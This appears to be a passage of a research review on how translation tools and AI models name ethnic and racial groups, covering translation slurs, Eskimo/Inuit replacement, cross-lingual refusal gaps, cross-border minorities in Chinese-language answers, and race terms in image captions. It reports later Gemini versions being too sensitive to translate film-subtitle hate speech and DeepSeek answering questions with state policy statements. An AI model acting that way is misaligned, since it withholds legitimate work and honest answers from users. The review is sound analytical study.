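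Testing WeChat only with birthday greetings would have revealed no problem, and much newer figures may have the same weakness. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured "added toxicity", meaning offensive content in a translation that is absent from the source. A classifier scored both texts, and the team corrected each score for the classifier's average in that language, then subtracted the source's score from the translation's. Across 207 languages, the classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations from each system tested, including Google's open model Gemma 3. The team concluded that none of the systems added toxicity to a meaningful degree.

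The result is encouraging, but the team warns that its sentences may be unlikely to provoke the problem. The WeChat evidence suggests that a suitable test would put a group's name in the same sentence as something unflattering. The test would also need to check for more than toxicity, because a dated name such as "Boer" for an Afrikaner could easily score as harmless.

### Apaches eating chips

Rykowska (2024), in *Racial and ethnic bias in machine translation and AI-generated texts*, looked at newer tools and found subtler changes. The idea for the study came from a Polish sentence meaning "Apaches eat chips", which DeepL and Google Translate both translated into German as *Apachen fressen Chips*. German has two common verbs for eating, *essen* for people and *fressen* for animals, and Rykowska considers *fressen* highly offensive when applied to people. Polish normally uses *jeść* for both,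 so a translator into German has to choose.

In this example, the group's name is unchanged and the insult is in the verb. The test for a substitution covers only the race term, so it doesn't flag this translation. A reviewer checking only group names would also mark *Apachen* as correct.

It is less clear that the programs used *fressen* because the sentence was about Apaches. Germans also use the verb, coarsely, for people who are stuffing themselves, and chips are a likely food for that. One could test this by changing one word at a time, as Sharkey did, and translating "Germans eat chips" and "Apaches eat bread". If the sentence about Germans also produced *fressen*, the explanation would lie with the chips. Rykowska's conference abstract reports no such comparison, and a single sentence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

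In the main study, Rykowska asked ChatGPT for 100 sentences about basic activities of ethnic, national and racial minorities, and also used translations of those sentences. Rykowska selected ten groups from the list and had ChatGPT write a short fictional story about each. The study covered English, German, French, Polish and Lithuanian, and Rykowska planned to analyze whether the stories were positive or negative in tone.

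The abstract describes the wording of all the texts as politically correct but their topics as very stereotypical. It gives no error rates, tone scores or count of how often ChatGPT replaced a name. It also does not identify the version of ChatGPT, which matters because the program has changed a great deal since. Its examples about group names come from English and Polish, not French or Lithuanian, and show little more than that the changes can happen.

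*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the story-writing part of this design on a much larger scale, with more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income or an origin in North America, and the team recorded what other traits the model gave the character. They kept a pairing of specified and invented traits only if it occurred at least twice as often as chance would predict. Every model produced pairings that a panel of British residents rated as harmful, such as high income with being Jewish. The harmful pairings varied with the language of the prompt and often involved groups that are prominent targets of prejudice where that language is spoken.

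This supports Rykowska's complaint about stereotyped topics, and suggests that it still applies to 2026 models. It isn't evidence about group names, because the prompts described origins by broad region, such as sub-Saharan Africa, and the ten languages did not include German, Polish or Lithuanian. The choice of raters is also a weakness, since people living in Britain may not recognise what is insulting in Hindi or Arabic.

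### "Eskimo" and "Inuit"

Rykowska also found that ChatGPT automatically replaced "Eskimo" with "Inuit". She argues that "Eskimo" isn't inappropriate, and that calling everyone it covers Inuit is more offensive because the term includes several peoples. The abstract cites a 1953 article on the name by the linguist Émile Benveniste.

The word's history gives some support to the second claim. Kaplan, in *Inuit or Eskimo*, reports that linguists derive "Eskimo" from a word in Innu, an Indigenous language of eastern Canada, meaning "netter of snowshoes", which is not insulting. But Kaplan also writes that many or even most Alaska Natives now find "Eskimo" unacceptable, largely because outsiders imposed it. The executive council of the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2010), which represents Inuit across the Arctic, called on researchers to write "Inuit" instead. The council noted in its resolution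 that "Eskimo" is not an Inuit word and that Inuit never adopted it. These statements are stronger evidence of how people receive the name today than a source from 1953.

Rykowska's first claim is stronger. Some of the people whom English speakers called Eskimos are Yupik. Many writers use "Inuit" for everyone, but Kaplan often prefers "Inuit and Yupik people". Several groups use more specific names for themselves, such as "Kalaallit" or "Greenlanders" among Inuit in Greenland and "Alutiiq" on Kodiak Island in Alaska. People on the Alaskan mainland write "Yup'ik" with an apostrophe, while those on St. Lawrence Island write "Yupik" without it.

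"Inuit" is a good replacement in a story set in Arctic Canada, but it may put a Yup'ik fisherman in the wrong group, and a Yup'ik reader could reasonably count it as a substitution. Keeping "Eskimo" wouldn't help him much either. If a model can tell from the text where the man lives, it should use the name his own community uses. Otherwise it should probably use Kaplan's longer phrase.

Automatic replacement can also damage a text that uses the old word for a reason. Rykowska's abstract, for example, refers to the "Eskimo-Aleut" languages, a family that includes the Yupik languages. Changing the name to "Inuit-Aleut" might make readers think it was a different family.

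### Corrections in one language but not another

In Rykowska's remaining example, a user asked ChatGPT in English for a text about "Gypsies", and it displayed a message that the expression was inappropriate. In Polish, it readily wrote a story about *Cyganie* without suggesting a name such as *Romowie* ("Roma"). Rykowska describes *Cyganie* as the direct and equally offensive counterpart of "Gypsies".

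According to the abstract, ChatGPT warned about the offensive name in one language but not in another when given the same request. The user had already written the name, so ChatGPT didn't introduce it. The abstract reports no case in which ChatGPT translated "Roma" in an English source as *Cyganie* in Polish. The English warning also isn't right for every reader, because "Gypsy" is an official census category in England and Wales, and many Romany people there use it for themselves.

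Rykowska infers that ChatGPT handles group names carefully only in English. One pair of words is weak evidence for this, but a larger, more recent test found a similar gap in refusals. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two models 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. A typical sentence named a group, followed by "is known for". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

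The paper gives GPT-5.2 a "refusal rate" of 17.8% for "Black person", which appears to be that group's share of the refusals (30 of 169). It can't be the share of sentences about Black people that the model refused, because each group appeared in 50 sentences and 17.8% of 50 is not a whole number. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, and the gap between the languages is much wider than the paper's wording suggests.

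Zhang and colleagues call these "false refusals" because they regard the sentences as neutral. That is debatable, since "A Black person is known for…" invites a generalisation about a race, and declining to complete it seems reasonable. On this view, Swahili speakers got the worse treatment. Stereotypes appeared in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's race completions in English and 51.2% in Swahili, though the refusals may explain much of the difference. The reported statistics imply about 600 race sentences per language, so if the judging model scored refusals as free of stereotypes, leaving them out would raise the English figure to about 47%.

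The Swahili sentences came from Google Translate, and native speakers found systematic errors in them, including in some group names. Clumsy wording could have affected the results, but only very clumsy wording would explain a drop from 169 refusals to zero. Safety training done mostly in English is the more likely cause.

The target language alone can also determine whether a model returns a translation. *MultiSlav* (2025) used two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2, to translate a standard set of sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 109 cases (0.55%) and PaLM-2 in 23 (0.12%). A manual check of all these cases found that they involved sensitive subjects such as racial stereotyping, drugs and explosives. One English sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, was translated correctly into Polish, but a content filter blocked the Czech translation, leaving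 a gap that a user could see.

*Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a talk at a symposium in Tilburg, compared how Google Translate and successive versions of Gemini translate hate speech in English film subtitles into Italian. Google Translate kept the slurs at full strength. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised them, and the latest versions often seemed too sensitive to do the task at all. The comparison was qualitative and used selected subtitles. Unlike in the WeChat case, the insult was already in the source, and the translator's job was to carry it over. Neither softening nor refusing is much use to a subtitler, because the racist characters in a film about racism need to sound racist.

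A project funded by the Polish National Science Centre may provide better evidence for Polish. Margaret Ohia-Nowak of Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin leads the project, which is about racial bias in Polish-language models. Her team will examine PLLuM, a model trained on Polish data, and the Polish version of ChatGPT, and will interview users of African, Roma and Asian descent, among others. The interviews could show whether Roma users find *Cyganie* as offensive as Rykowska does, and in which contexts. The team also plans to build a tool for testing Polish models for bias.

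### macht.sprache. and the limits of a word list

A tool called macht.sprache., a play on the German words for "power" and "language", already warns translators about sensitive names in English and German. Anna von Rath and Lucy Gasser, who wrote the Goethe-Institut's guide to race terms, started it in 2021 with two developers, Timur Çelikel and Kolja Lange. Von Rath and Gasser also run poco.lit., an online platform for postcolonial literature. They often used translation programs in their work and found many of the results "terribly problematic", as von Rath says in the Goethe-Institut's *De-biasing Translation Tools*.

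The project centres on a database where any registered user can add a term, propose translations and discuss examples from books, newspapers or films. Its Text Checker highlights every word in a text that matches the database and shows a definition, possible translations and advice from the project's translation guidelines. The user then decides how to translate the word. In 2022, a browser extension brought the same help to Google Translate and added highlighting for words that refer to people and have a grammatical gender in German (poco.lit., *The macht.sprache. extension is here!*, 2022). The extension now also works with DeepL.

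Listed words are hard to find in a text because the database stores each term in its basic form, while German adjectives and nouns change their endings and "person of color" may appear as "People of Colour". poco.lit.'s *macht.sprache. behind the Scenes 3* (2021) describes three ways to find these variants. Matching words with similar spelling would connect "Aboriginal" with "Aborigine" but could also confuse "emotion" with "emoticon". Software that reduces each word to its basic form is another option, but it doesn't connect a verb such as "decolonise" with the noun "decolonisation". Typing in every variant by hand would be the most precise method, but it was too much work for four people on short-term grants. The team chose the software and added some variants by hand.

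The checker also flags ordinary words that have a racial sense, even when they aren't used that way. In the team's example, a white woman sits in the garden of her white villa. The checker highlights "white" and offers a definition about people who have easier access to work and education, which doesn't apply to the villa. Software can work out whether an adjective describes a person or a building, but the team expected to run out of money before adding this. It chose to flag too much rather than too little, so a translator working on a novel that often mentions white houses may soon learn to ignore the highlights.

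Even with perfect matching, a list would catch only some of the changes described so far. The table assumes that the checker has only the finished translation and that the list contains the usual offensive and outdated names.

| Change | Would a word list catch it? |
|---|---|
| *Hei laowai* becomes the N-word | Yes |
| "People of color" becomes *farbige Menschen* | Yes, if the matching allows for German endings |
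| Apaches *fressen* instead of *essen* | Only if the checker can tell that people are doing the eating |
| A Yup'ik man becomes "Inuit" | No, because "Inuit" is an accepted name |
| A White woman becomes "European" | No, because "European" is an ordinary word |
| "The Black doctor" becomes "the doctor" | No, because there is no word left to highlight |

The list works when the new word is offensive in any context, so it would probably have stopped WeChat's slur before it reached James. In the last three rows, the translation looks harmless by itself, and the change can be found only by comparing it with the source.

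A list also has to be updated as the language changes. Von Rath says new terms often start among activists, pass through universities, and take years to reach the mainstream and then a few more to reach translation programs. A community of users was meant to keep the database more current than the programs are, and to bring in other points of view, which von Rath wanted because the small team shares "a certain view of the world". Both depend on people joining in. The macht.sprache. extension has 91 users in Chrome's extension store, and its latest version dates from March 2023.

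## Cross-border ethnic groups described by a single country

A text can name an ethnic group correctly but wrongly place the whole group in one country. The Palaung, or Ta'ang, number more than half a million. Most live in Myanmar, with smaller populations in Thailand and in Yunnan, a province in southwestern China. The Chinese government calls them De'ang. When asked in Chinese where the De'ang live, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 placed them mainly in Yunnan, with some in northern Myanmar.

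Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) collected this answer in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, a study of nine communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border. The study calls the pattern "identity ossification", meaning that the model reduces a cross-border identity to a single national one unless the prompt asks for something else. The other eight communities are the Dai, Miao (Hmong), Lisu, Wa, Jingpo (Kachin), Hani (Akha), Lahu and Dulong (Rawang).

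All nine are among the 56 groups (*minzu*) that China officially recognises. The categories go back to a 1950s classification project, and they don't always match the names and boundaries that people use across the border. For example, China counts the Akha as Hani, while in Thailand they are known as a separate people.

### How the test works

The lead author first wrote a "knowledge card" for each community, based on ethnographic, historical and linguistic research. People with ties to the community or expertise in the region then reviewed the card. Each card covers where the people live, what they call themselves, how they migrated, what religion they follow, and which customs they share across the border.

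The card for the Dai distinguishes three similar names. "Dai" is the official Chinese category, "Tai" covers a wider family of peoples with related languages, and "Thai" usually refers to Thailand or its citizens. Confusing them can easily replace an ethnicity with a nationality, as when a writer calls a Tai village in Laos "Thai", which gives its people the wrong nationality.

The team then wrote eleven open questions about each community, in English and Chinese, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people". Each open question had a matching yes-or-no question about a cross-border fact on the card. The team asked the two separately so the yes-or-no question couldn't give the model a hint. Testing two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, produced 396 open answers, each paired with a yes-or-no answer.

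If a model is wrong about which countries a cross-border ethnic group lives in, it may describe the group as belonging to one country because it lacks that information. A model that gets the countries right and still writes this way had the information but did not use it.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scored every open answer on four scales, for a total between 4 and 12.

| Scale | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
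|---|---|---|---|
| Ties across the border | None mentioned | Mentioned briefly | Described explicitly |
| Identity | A fixed category | Some hesitation | Fluid identity accepted as legitimate |
| Culture | Treated as unrelated | Similarity noted | Shared origins described |
| Organisation | Centred on one state | Several countries, but still centred on states | Centred on the community |

To check Claude's scores, the team recruited one annotator from each community, who also had to be trained in ethnology. Each scored 16 answers. Their agreement with Claude was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Because the annotators used the same scales and cards as Claude, their agreement shows that Claude applied the rules much as an informed person would, but it doesn't test the rules themselves.

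### The De'ang as an example

The study treats the De'ang and the Palaung as one community, linked by related languages, tea culture, Theravada Buddhism and shared rituals. By that standard, DeepSeek's answer reverses the proportions, since most of the community lives in Myanmar. The researchers classed the answer as one that mentions cross-border ties but treats them as secondary, which fits its wording, since Myanmar appears only after "in addition".

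The answer is easier to defend if "De'ang" means only the group that China recognises under that name, whose members live mainly in Yunnan. A Chinese reader may well understand the word that way, but would not learn from the answer that most of the wider ethnic group lives in another country, where it goes by another name.

The yes-or-no questions suggest that the models also lacked some facts about the De'ang. In both Chinese and English, both models wrongly answered a question about the community's mixture of religious traditions. In four cases involving the De'ang or the Hani, both models answered a factual question wrongly in Chinese but correctly in English. The language of a question can therefore affect which facts a model gets right, as well as how it describes a group.

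### How often it happened

The researchers read the low-scoring answers, described five recurring patterns, and had a model label all 396 answers for those patterns. At least one pattern appeared in 130 answers (32.8%). Both models showed the patterns more often in Chinese than in English. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek in Chinese. GPT-5.1 in Chinese and DeepSeek in English had a combined rate of 29% (58 of 198 answers).

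One of the two most common patterns was presenting the community mainly as a Chinese minority. When asked in Chinese what the Wa are, DeepSeek described their culture at length without mentioning Wa State in Myanmar, and the answer scored 4, the minimum.

More rarely, the model stated government policy instead of answering. One question asked whether a person could be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, a name used on both sides of the border. DeepSeek replied in Chinese that all ethnic groups are equal members of the Chinese national family under the leadership of the Communist Party. The team found 14 such responses, all from DeepSeek.

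The researchers repeated the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Max, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Questions in Chinese again produced more ossification than questions in English in all three models. Only Qwen replaced answers with policy statements, in nine cases. Two Chinese models are too few to generalize about Chinese models, but the repeated result is unlikely to be specific to DeepSeek or the first judge.

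A much larger study on a different subject found a similar effect of language. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian, but in only about half of answers in other languages. Asking in Chinese raised mentions of Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, by 19 percentage points.

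In that study, however, only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers presented a single claimant as settled fact. The language usually changed who was mentioned without removing rival claimants. DeepSeek's answer about the De'ang similarly still mentions Myanmar, but in second place.

### Missing knowledge or missing emphasis

Sun and colleagues argue that the main problem is how models frame their answers, because knowing the relevant fact did not lead to a better narrative. The table gives the average narrative score, with the number of answers in brackets.

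| Answers | Fact correct | Fact wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 8.50 (316) | 8.35 (80) |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.99 (180) | 8.59 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.84 (136) | 8.29 (62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the three additional models, answers paired with a correct fact also scored about the same as the others (8.45 versus 8.79).

This comparison is weaker than it looks because each yes-or-no question tests one fact, while the score covers the whole narrative. A model could be wrong about whether Dai and northern Thai scripts are related and still describe the Dai as a people of four countries. The yes-or-no answers were also unstable. When the team asked each question three times, DeepSeek gave the same answer every time to only 71.7% of the Chinese questions. Such random variation would hide a real link between knowledge and narrative if one existed.

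The correct answer also seems to have always been "yes", so a model that tends to agree could pass without knowing much. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions had almost no effect on the results, but this doesn't rule out a tendency to agree. A few questions about invented connections would have tested for it.

Cases where a model got the fact right but its narrative still showed a pattern are better evidence for the framing explanation. DeepSeek answered 67 of its 99 Chinese yes-or-no questions correctly, and 62 of its 99 Chinese narratives showed at least one of the five patterns, so at least 30 cases must have had both. In one example from the study, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but denied any cross-border connection when answering the open question about that culture. Ignorance can't easily explain cases like these,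 though it may explain some of the others.

Repeating the same question with the missing context added shows more clearly whether a model has learned something it didn't express. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-4o, which answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had learned the Japanese answer but didn't give it when the language of the question was the only link to Japan.

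Their wider test used multiple-choice questions about local names, cities and customs in four languages besides English. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt was in English and named the user's country than when it was in the local language without naming it. Weaker skill in the local language could account for part of this gap. But adding one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, narrowed the gap greatly, which suggests that the models already contained much of the knowledge.

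*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers vary by country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, although it matched the correct local answer only 26% of the time. When the prompt named the country, American answers still tended to make up a larger share of mistakes in the more accurate models than in the less accurate ones. A model's default can therefore persist even after the user supplies the context.

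The same method would work for the De'ang. Someone could ask DeepSeek the original question again, adding "including those who live outside China". A full account of the Palaung in Myanmar would show that the first answer had left out information the model could supply.

### When one country is a reasonable answer

Some one-country answers are reasonable. A short reply in Chinese to a question about the De'ang could reasonably focus on Yunnan, and a French reader asking about Basques might want to hear mainly about the French side of the border. The scoring makes little allowance for such answers. According to Sun and colleagues, an answer can be accurate about one country and still score low if it presents the community there as the whole group. The answer "in China, the De'ang live mainly in Yunnan" would avoid that false impression but could still lose points for omitting Myanmar.

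The scoring also doesn't penalise answers that exaggerate the unity of two related peoples, because the team recorded factual errors separately. This matters most where the relationship is open to dispute. Dulong and Rawang had the highest rate of ossification, at 48%, compared with 14% for Jingpo and Kachin. One Dulong answer from GPT-5.1 lost points because it described a festival as specific to the Dulong and not generally regarded as shared with the Rawang. That deduction is justified only if the card is right about the festival.

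The 18 answers that denied or limited a shared tradition scored only slightly lower than the rest, averaging 8.11 compared with 8.48. An answer has to discuss both communities to deny a connection, and this may earn it points on the other scales. Sun and colleagues call 32.8% a lower bound because their five patterns may miss other kinds of ossification. But the figure could also be too high, since it includes denials that barely lowered the score and may include answers with good reason to focus on China.

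The wording of the Chinese questions also made a national answer more likely. One English question is about the "ethnicity" of someone whose parents are Dai from China but who grew up in Thailand. The Chinese version uses *minzu*, a word that also names the official category. Another question is whether someone can be "both Dai and Thai". In English this could mean a Dai person with Thai citizenship, but the Chinese version uses *Tàizú* (泰族), the name of an ethnic group, for "Thai". The team wrote the questions to sound natural in each language and acknowledges that Chinese may supply a ready-made national category. Some of the difference between the languages may therefore come from the questions.

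These objections apply more to the answers that briefly mentioned other countries, whose scores a reader could reasonably dispute. They don't justify the policy statements, which didn't answer the question.

### Testing for the same effect in translation

These answers resemble a geographic substitution, such as "European" for "White", because they use a place to define who belongs to the group, but the model was writing new text. The question about the De'ang contained their name, and the answer repeated it, so no race term changed and there is no substitution rate to calculate. A translation can be checked against its source to see which people and countries it should mention, but Sun and colleagues had to compare each answer with their own account of the community.

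The 62.6% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often DeepSeek would change a group's name when translating. A direct test would need source sentences that let the model either keep or change the name, such as "An Akha woman sells cloth at a market in Thailand". The model could keep the name by using the Chinese word for the Akha, *Ākǎrén* (阿卡人). Two possible errors, neither of them recorded, are using *Hānízú* (哈尼族), which would put the woman in an official Chinese category, and calling her "a Thai woman", which would replace her ethnicity with a presumed nationality.

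The Palaung would make a harder test because their usual Chinese name, *Dé'ángzú* (德昂族), is also the official category, and a translator may have no better word that readers would recognise. An evaluator who counted it as a substitution would be penalising the model for a limit of the language. Readers from both sides of the border would need to agree on which names to accept before anyone scored a translation.

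Scoring should focus on the group's name and any country attached to it, since a translation can be good overall and still get these wrong. One model for this is *From Words to Worlds* (2026), which sorts translation errors into seven types, including omission, and applies those types only to phrases with a cultural meaning. A test for cross-border groups would also need to record when a translation adds a country or narrows a name to one state's category.

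Existing translation collections may not be reliable enough to supply a test's correct answers. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) calls for a better multilingual machine translation benchmark. Speakers would have to check any reference translations before they were used.

The test should also include a direct question about the Chinese word for "Akha", to separate missing knowledge from a habit of framing. If the model answers *Ākǎrén* but writes *Hānízú* in the translation, missing knowledge doesn't explain the change. The test would need to repeat each sentence several times and include groups that live in only one country, to show whether the model makes this kind of change more often for groups that live in several.

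## Race terms in image captions and automatic labels

A vision-language model describing a photograph of a nurse may write "a nurse", "a Black nurse" or "an African American nurse". A program sorting photographs for a database may have to put the same nurse into one of seven racial categories. Systems that handle pictures of people may therefore have to decide whether to mention race, which word to use for it, and which category to choose from a fixed list.

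A single project can label a person's race but leave it out of the caption for the same photograph. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used one model to label the perceived race of people in web photographs and another to write captions about them. The paper's example captions mention long black hair, a dark blazer and a brown sweater, and one describes "traditional Middle Eastern attire". None names the person's race, although the labelling model assigned one to each person.

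### When captions mention race

*When AI Describes Race?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, tested captioning models on three sets of faces. UTKFace and FairFace are widely used in research, while TSE shows Brazilians and records both their self-declared race and the race others assigned to them. The captions often omitted White people's race but named other people's, at rates that varied by group. White was therefore often the default, even though the study centred on Brazil, where most people aren't White.

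Long before these models, human captioners also mentioned race more often for Black people than for White people. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched for race words in COCO, a large photograph collection used to train many captioning models, with five human-written captions per image. They checked by hand whether "white" and "black" described a person. Captioners named the race of people who appeared White 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.54% for people who appeared Black, or 18 times as often. When they called someone White, they mentioned a person of another race in the same caption 26.9% of the time, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

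Both percentages are estimates, because the team had skin-colour labels for only one part of COCO and assumed that the part they searched showed a similar mix of people. Captioners mentioned race less than 1% of the time for Black people, so the gap in COCO is large only in relative terms.

Zhao and colleagues then trained six captioning models on COCO. Five never produced a race word, and rarity in the training captions doesn't fully explain this. One of the five never produced "Japanese", which appeared 69 times in the training captions, but it produced "soaked" six times, though that word appeared only 61 times. The sixth model used racial words in two captions and cultural words in twelve. For ten of those fourteen photographs, no human captioner had used any racial or cultural word, and the paper includes examples where the model's captions described people as "Indian" and "Mexican"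 when neither word applied. Fourteen captions are too few for a useful error rate, but they show that a captioning model can add a group name that is absent from the human captions.

The default also appears in models that match text to images without generating text. CLIP, released by OpenAI, scores how well text fits an image, and developers have built it into many later vision-language models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises research by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, who found that CLIP tended to match White and male faces with the label "person" and other faces with labels that stated a race or gender. Linguists call this pattern markedness. For example, English speakers who say "woman doctor" but rarely "man doctor" mark the woman and treat the man as the usual case.

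The same default can appear in image generators. Sourojit Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion produced pictures that most resembled light-skinned Western men when given the prompt "a person".

Girrbach and colleagues identified the topics most strongly associated with each group in nearly 200 million captions of people in web photographs. South Asian men were associated with cricket, Bollywood and kabaddi, a contact sport popular in South Asia. White people were associated with more general subjects, such as ageing, management, pregnancy and flowers. The team takes this as confirmation that White people are the default in the photograph collection. But a model wrote the captions, so the pattern could come from the model as well as from the collection.

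### Which words the captions use

*VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on word choice. The team collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of five racial groups, two genders and seven occupations. Each of six models described every photograph 16 times, producing 11,200 descriptions per model. The team then used the method from *Marked Personas* to find words that a model used disproportionately for each group.

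The table lists the racial, ethnic and national words that made it into each model's short list of about ten distinctive words.

| Model | Descriptions of Black people | Descriptions of White people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | african, american | None |
| GPT-4o | None | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | africanamerican, american, black | None |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | None | None |
| LLaVA 1.6 | None | None |
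| Midjourney | black, african, american, afrocaribbean | None |

For White people, the lists contain words such as "blond", "barrister" and "pasta", but neither "white" nor "Caucasian". Huang and colleagues conclude that the models name White people's race far less often than Black or Asian people's. Three of the six models, however, had no race word in their lists for Black people either. Llama's list has "skin" and "dark", which suggests that it sometimes described Black people's colour instead of naming their race. Newer models have replaced most of these six, so the lists are better evidence of a pattern than of what current models write.

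The lists also leave some doubt about which terms the models used. The software counted single words, so "African American" would appear as two entries, while "africanamerican" is probably "African-American" with the hyphen removed. GPT-4V's list includes "african" and "american", but we can't tell from the word counts whether the model always wrote "African American" or sometimes wrote only "African", which names a place of origin.

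"African American" may be wrong even when the person is Black. According to the American Medical Association's guidance, "Black" and "African American" are not interchangeable. The team searched for photographs by race, gender and occupation but not by country, so a Black nurse in London could easily be among them. Midjourney used more specific terms for other groups. Its list for Asian people includes "chinese", "japanese", "vietnamese" and "thai", and its list for Middle Eastern people includes "saudi" and "muslim". A face doesn't show a person's nationality or religion, although clothing or a sign in the background may suggest them.

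With only ten photographs per combination, one recognisable person can also affect a list of distinctive words. Gemini's list for Black people includes "embiid" and its list for White people includes "nowitzki", presumably the basketball players Joel Embiid and Dirk Nowitzki. Embiid was born in Cameroon and Nowitzki in Germany, so "African" and "European" would be accurate for them, though not for most people in the photographs.

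Another weakness of photographs found on the web is that the people in them differ in more than race. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by generating their pictures with AI. They made four versions of each scene, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, and kept the background nearly identical. They then had four open models describe ten of the scenes, write stories about them, and write from the point of view of the person in the picture. The models often used "African-American" and "Black" in texts about Black people, but did not use "Caucasian" or "white" in the same way for white people. Because the scenes matched, differences in setting or occupation can't easily explain the gap.

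Counts of "Caucasian" in model captions are hard to find. Its absence from the *VISBIAS* lists is some evidence that it was uncommon, because the word has few other uses in captions. The absence of "white" is weaker evidence. Doctors wear white coats and cooks wear white aprons whatever their race, so a model could call some people White without the word standing out statistically. A proper count would have to separate uses of "white" for people from uses for clothing, as Zhao and colleagues did by hand for COCO. It would also have to look at captions that name a White person's race, because "Caucasian" could be rare overall and still be a model's usual choice in those captions.

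### Choosing from a fixed list

Unlike a captioning model, a model answering a multiple-choice question about race usually can't leave race out. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine small open models on about 2,000 faces from FairFace, with equal numbers from seven groups and two genders. The models had to choose one of seven race labels, with no option for "unclear". Each model saw every face in a tight crop and in a looser one that included some background.

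The results below are for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. A model that guessed at random would be right about 14% of the time.

| Label in FairFace | Correct, tight crop | Correct, loose crop |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Black | 88.7% | 83.8% |
| White | 79.6% | 62.0% |
| Indian | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| Latino Hispanic | 24.3% | 51.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 22.2% | 33.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.5% | 19.7% |

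In the tight crops, LLaVA called 73% of the Southeast Asian faces East Asian, 45% of the Middle Eastern faces White and 37% of the Latino faces White. Calling a Middle Eastern face White is an error only because FairFace has a separate Middle Eastern label. It would have been correct under the older American definition of White.

A looser crop more than doubled LLaVA's accuracy for Latino faces, possibly because the model used hair, clothes or scenery as clues. But its accuracy for White faces fell by almost 18 percentage points, which would be expected if it had simply answered "Latino Hispanic" more often. Checking this would require knowing how it labelled the White faces it got wrong in the looser crop. Either way, someone using the model to label a photograph collection could change the recorded number of Latino people just by changing the crop.

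Some models did better, such as InternVL2.5, which got 69% of all the looser crops right, compared with 60% for LLaVA. Others did much worse, including several diffusion models, which fill in all parts of an answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these, MMaDA, labelled no Southeast Asian faces correctly in either crop.

These scores measure agreement with the people who labelled FairFace, not with the people in the photographs. Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that the labels record perceived race, which is especially uncertain for Latino and Southeast Asian faces. They argue that this uncertainty can't explain all the errors, because different models made different ones. For example, two versions of LaViDa shared an image-processing component and training procedure but used different language models. In the tight crops, one labelled 63% of Latino faces East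 Asian, while the other more often chose Indian or White.

Girrbach and colleagues applied a fixed list of racial and ethnic categories on a far larger scale. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million pictures and their web captions, which developers have used to train image generators and versions of CLIP. A detection program found 276.8 million people in the pictures. The team excluded those who took up too few pixels to judge, and a second program labeled the remaining 199.9 million by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The list had seven racial and ethnic groups (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) and an "unclear" option.

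To train this second program, the team listed countries and related terms for each group and retrieved pictures whose web captions contained at least one of them. Three vision-language models then labelled a million pictures per group. The team kept only pictures on which all three models agreed, and used 25,000 from each group, plus 25,000 "unclear" ones. This reverses a geographic substitution, since place names helped decide which pictures would represent a race.

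Requiring the three models to agree removes many mistakes, but it also removes people whose appearance doesn't match what the models associate with their group. A program trained on the remaining pictures learns each group's typical or stereotypical appearance. The team accepts this to some extent, and writes that it studies race as "a set of stereotypes" because AI models encode such biases. The program's 87.4% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test pictures had passed the same filter, which left unusually clear cases.

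A check against human judgement gave a lower figure. Two people labelled 648 of the pictures, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the share of pictures on which two labellers agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's average kappa against the two people was 0.638, nearly as high as the 0.654 they scored against each other. If the two people used the eight possible labels about equally often, 0.654 means that they agreed on only about 70% of the pictures.

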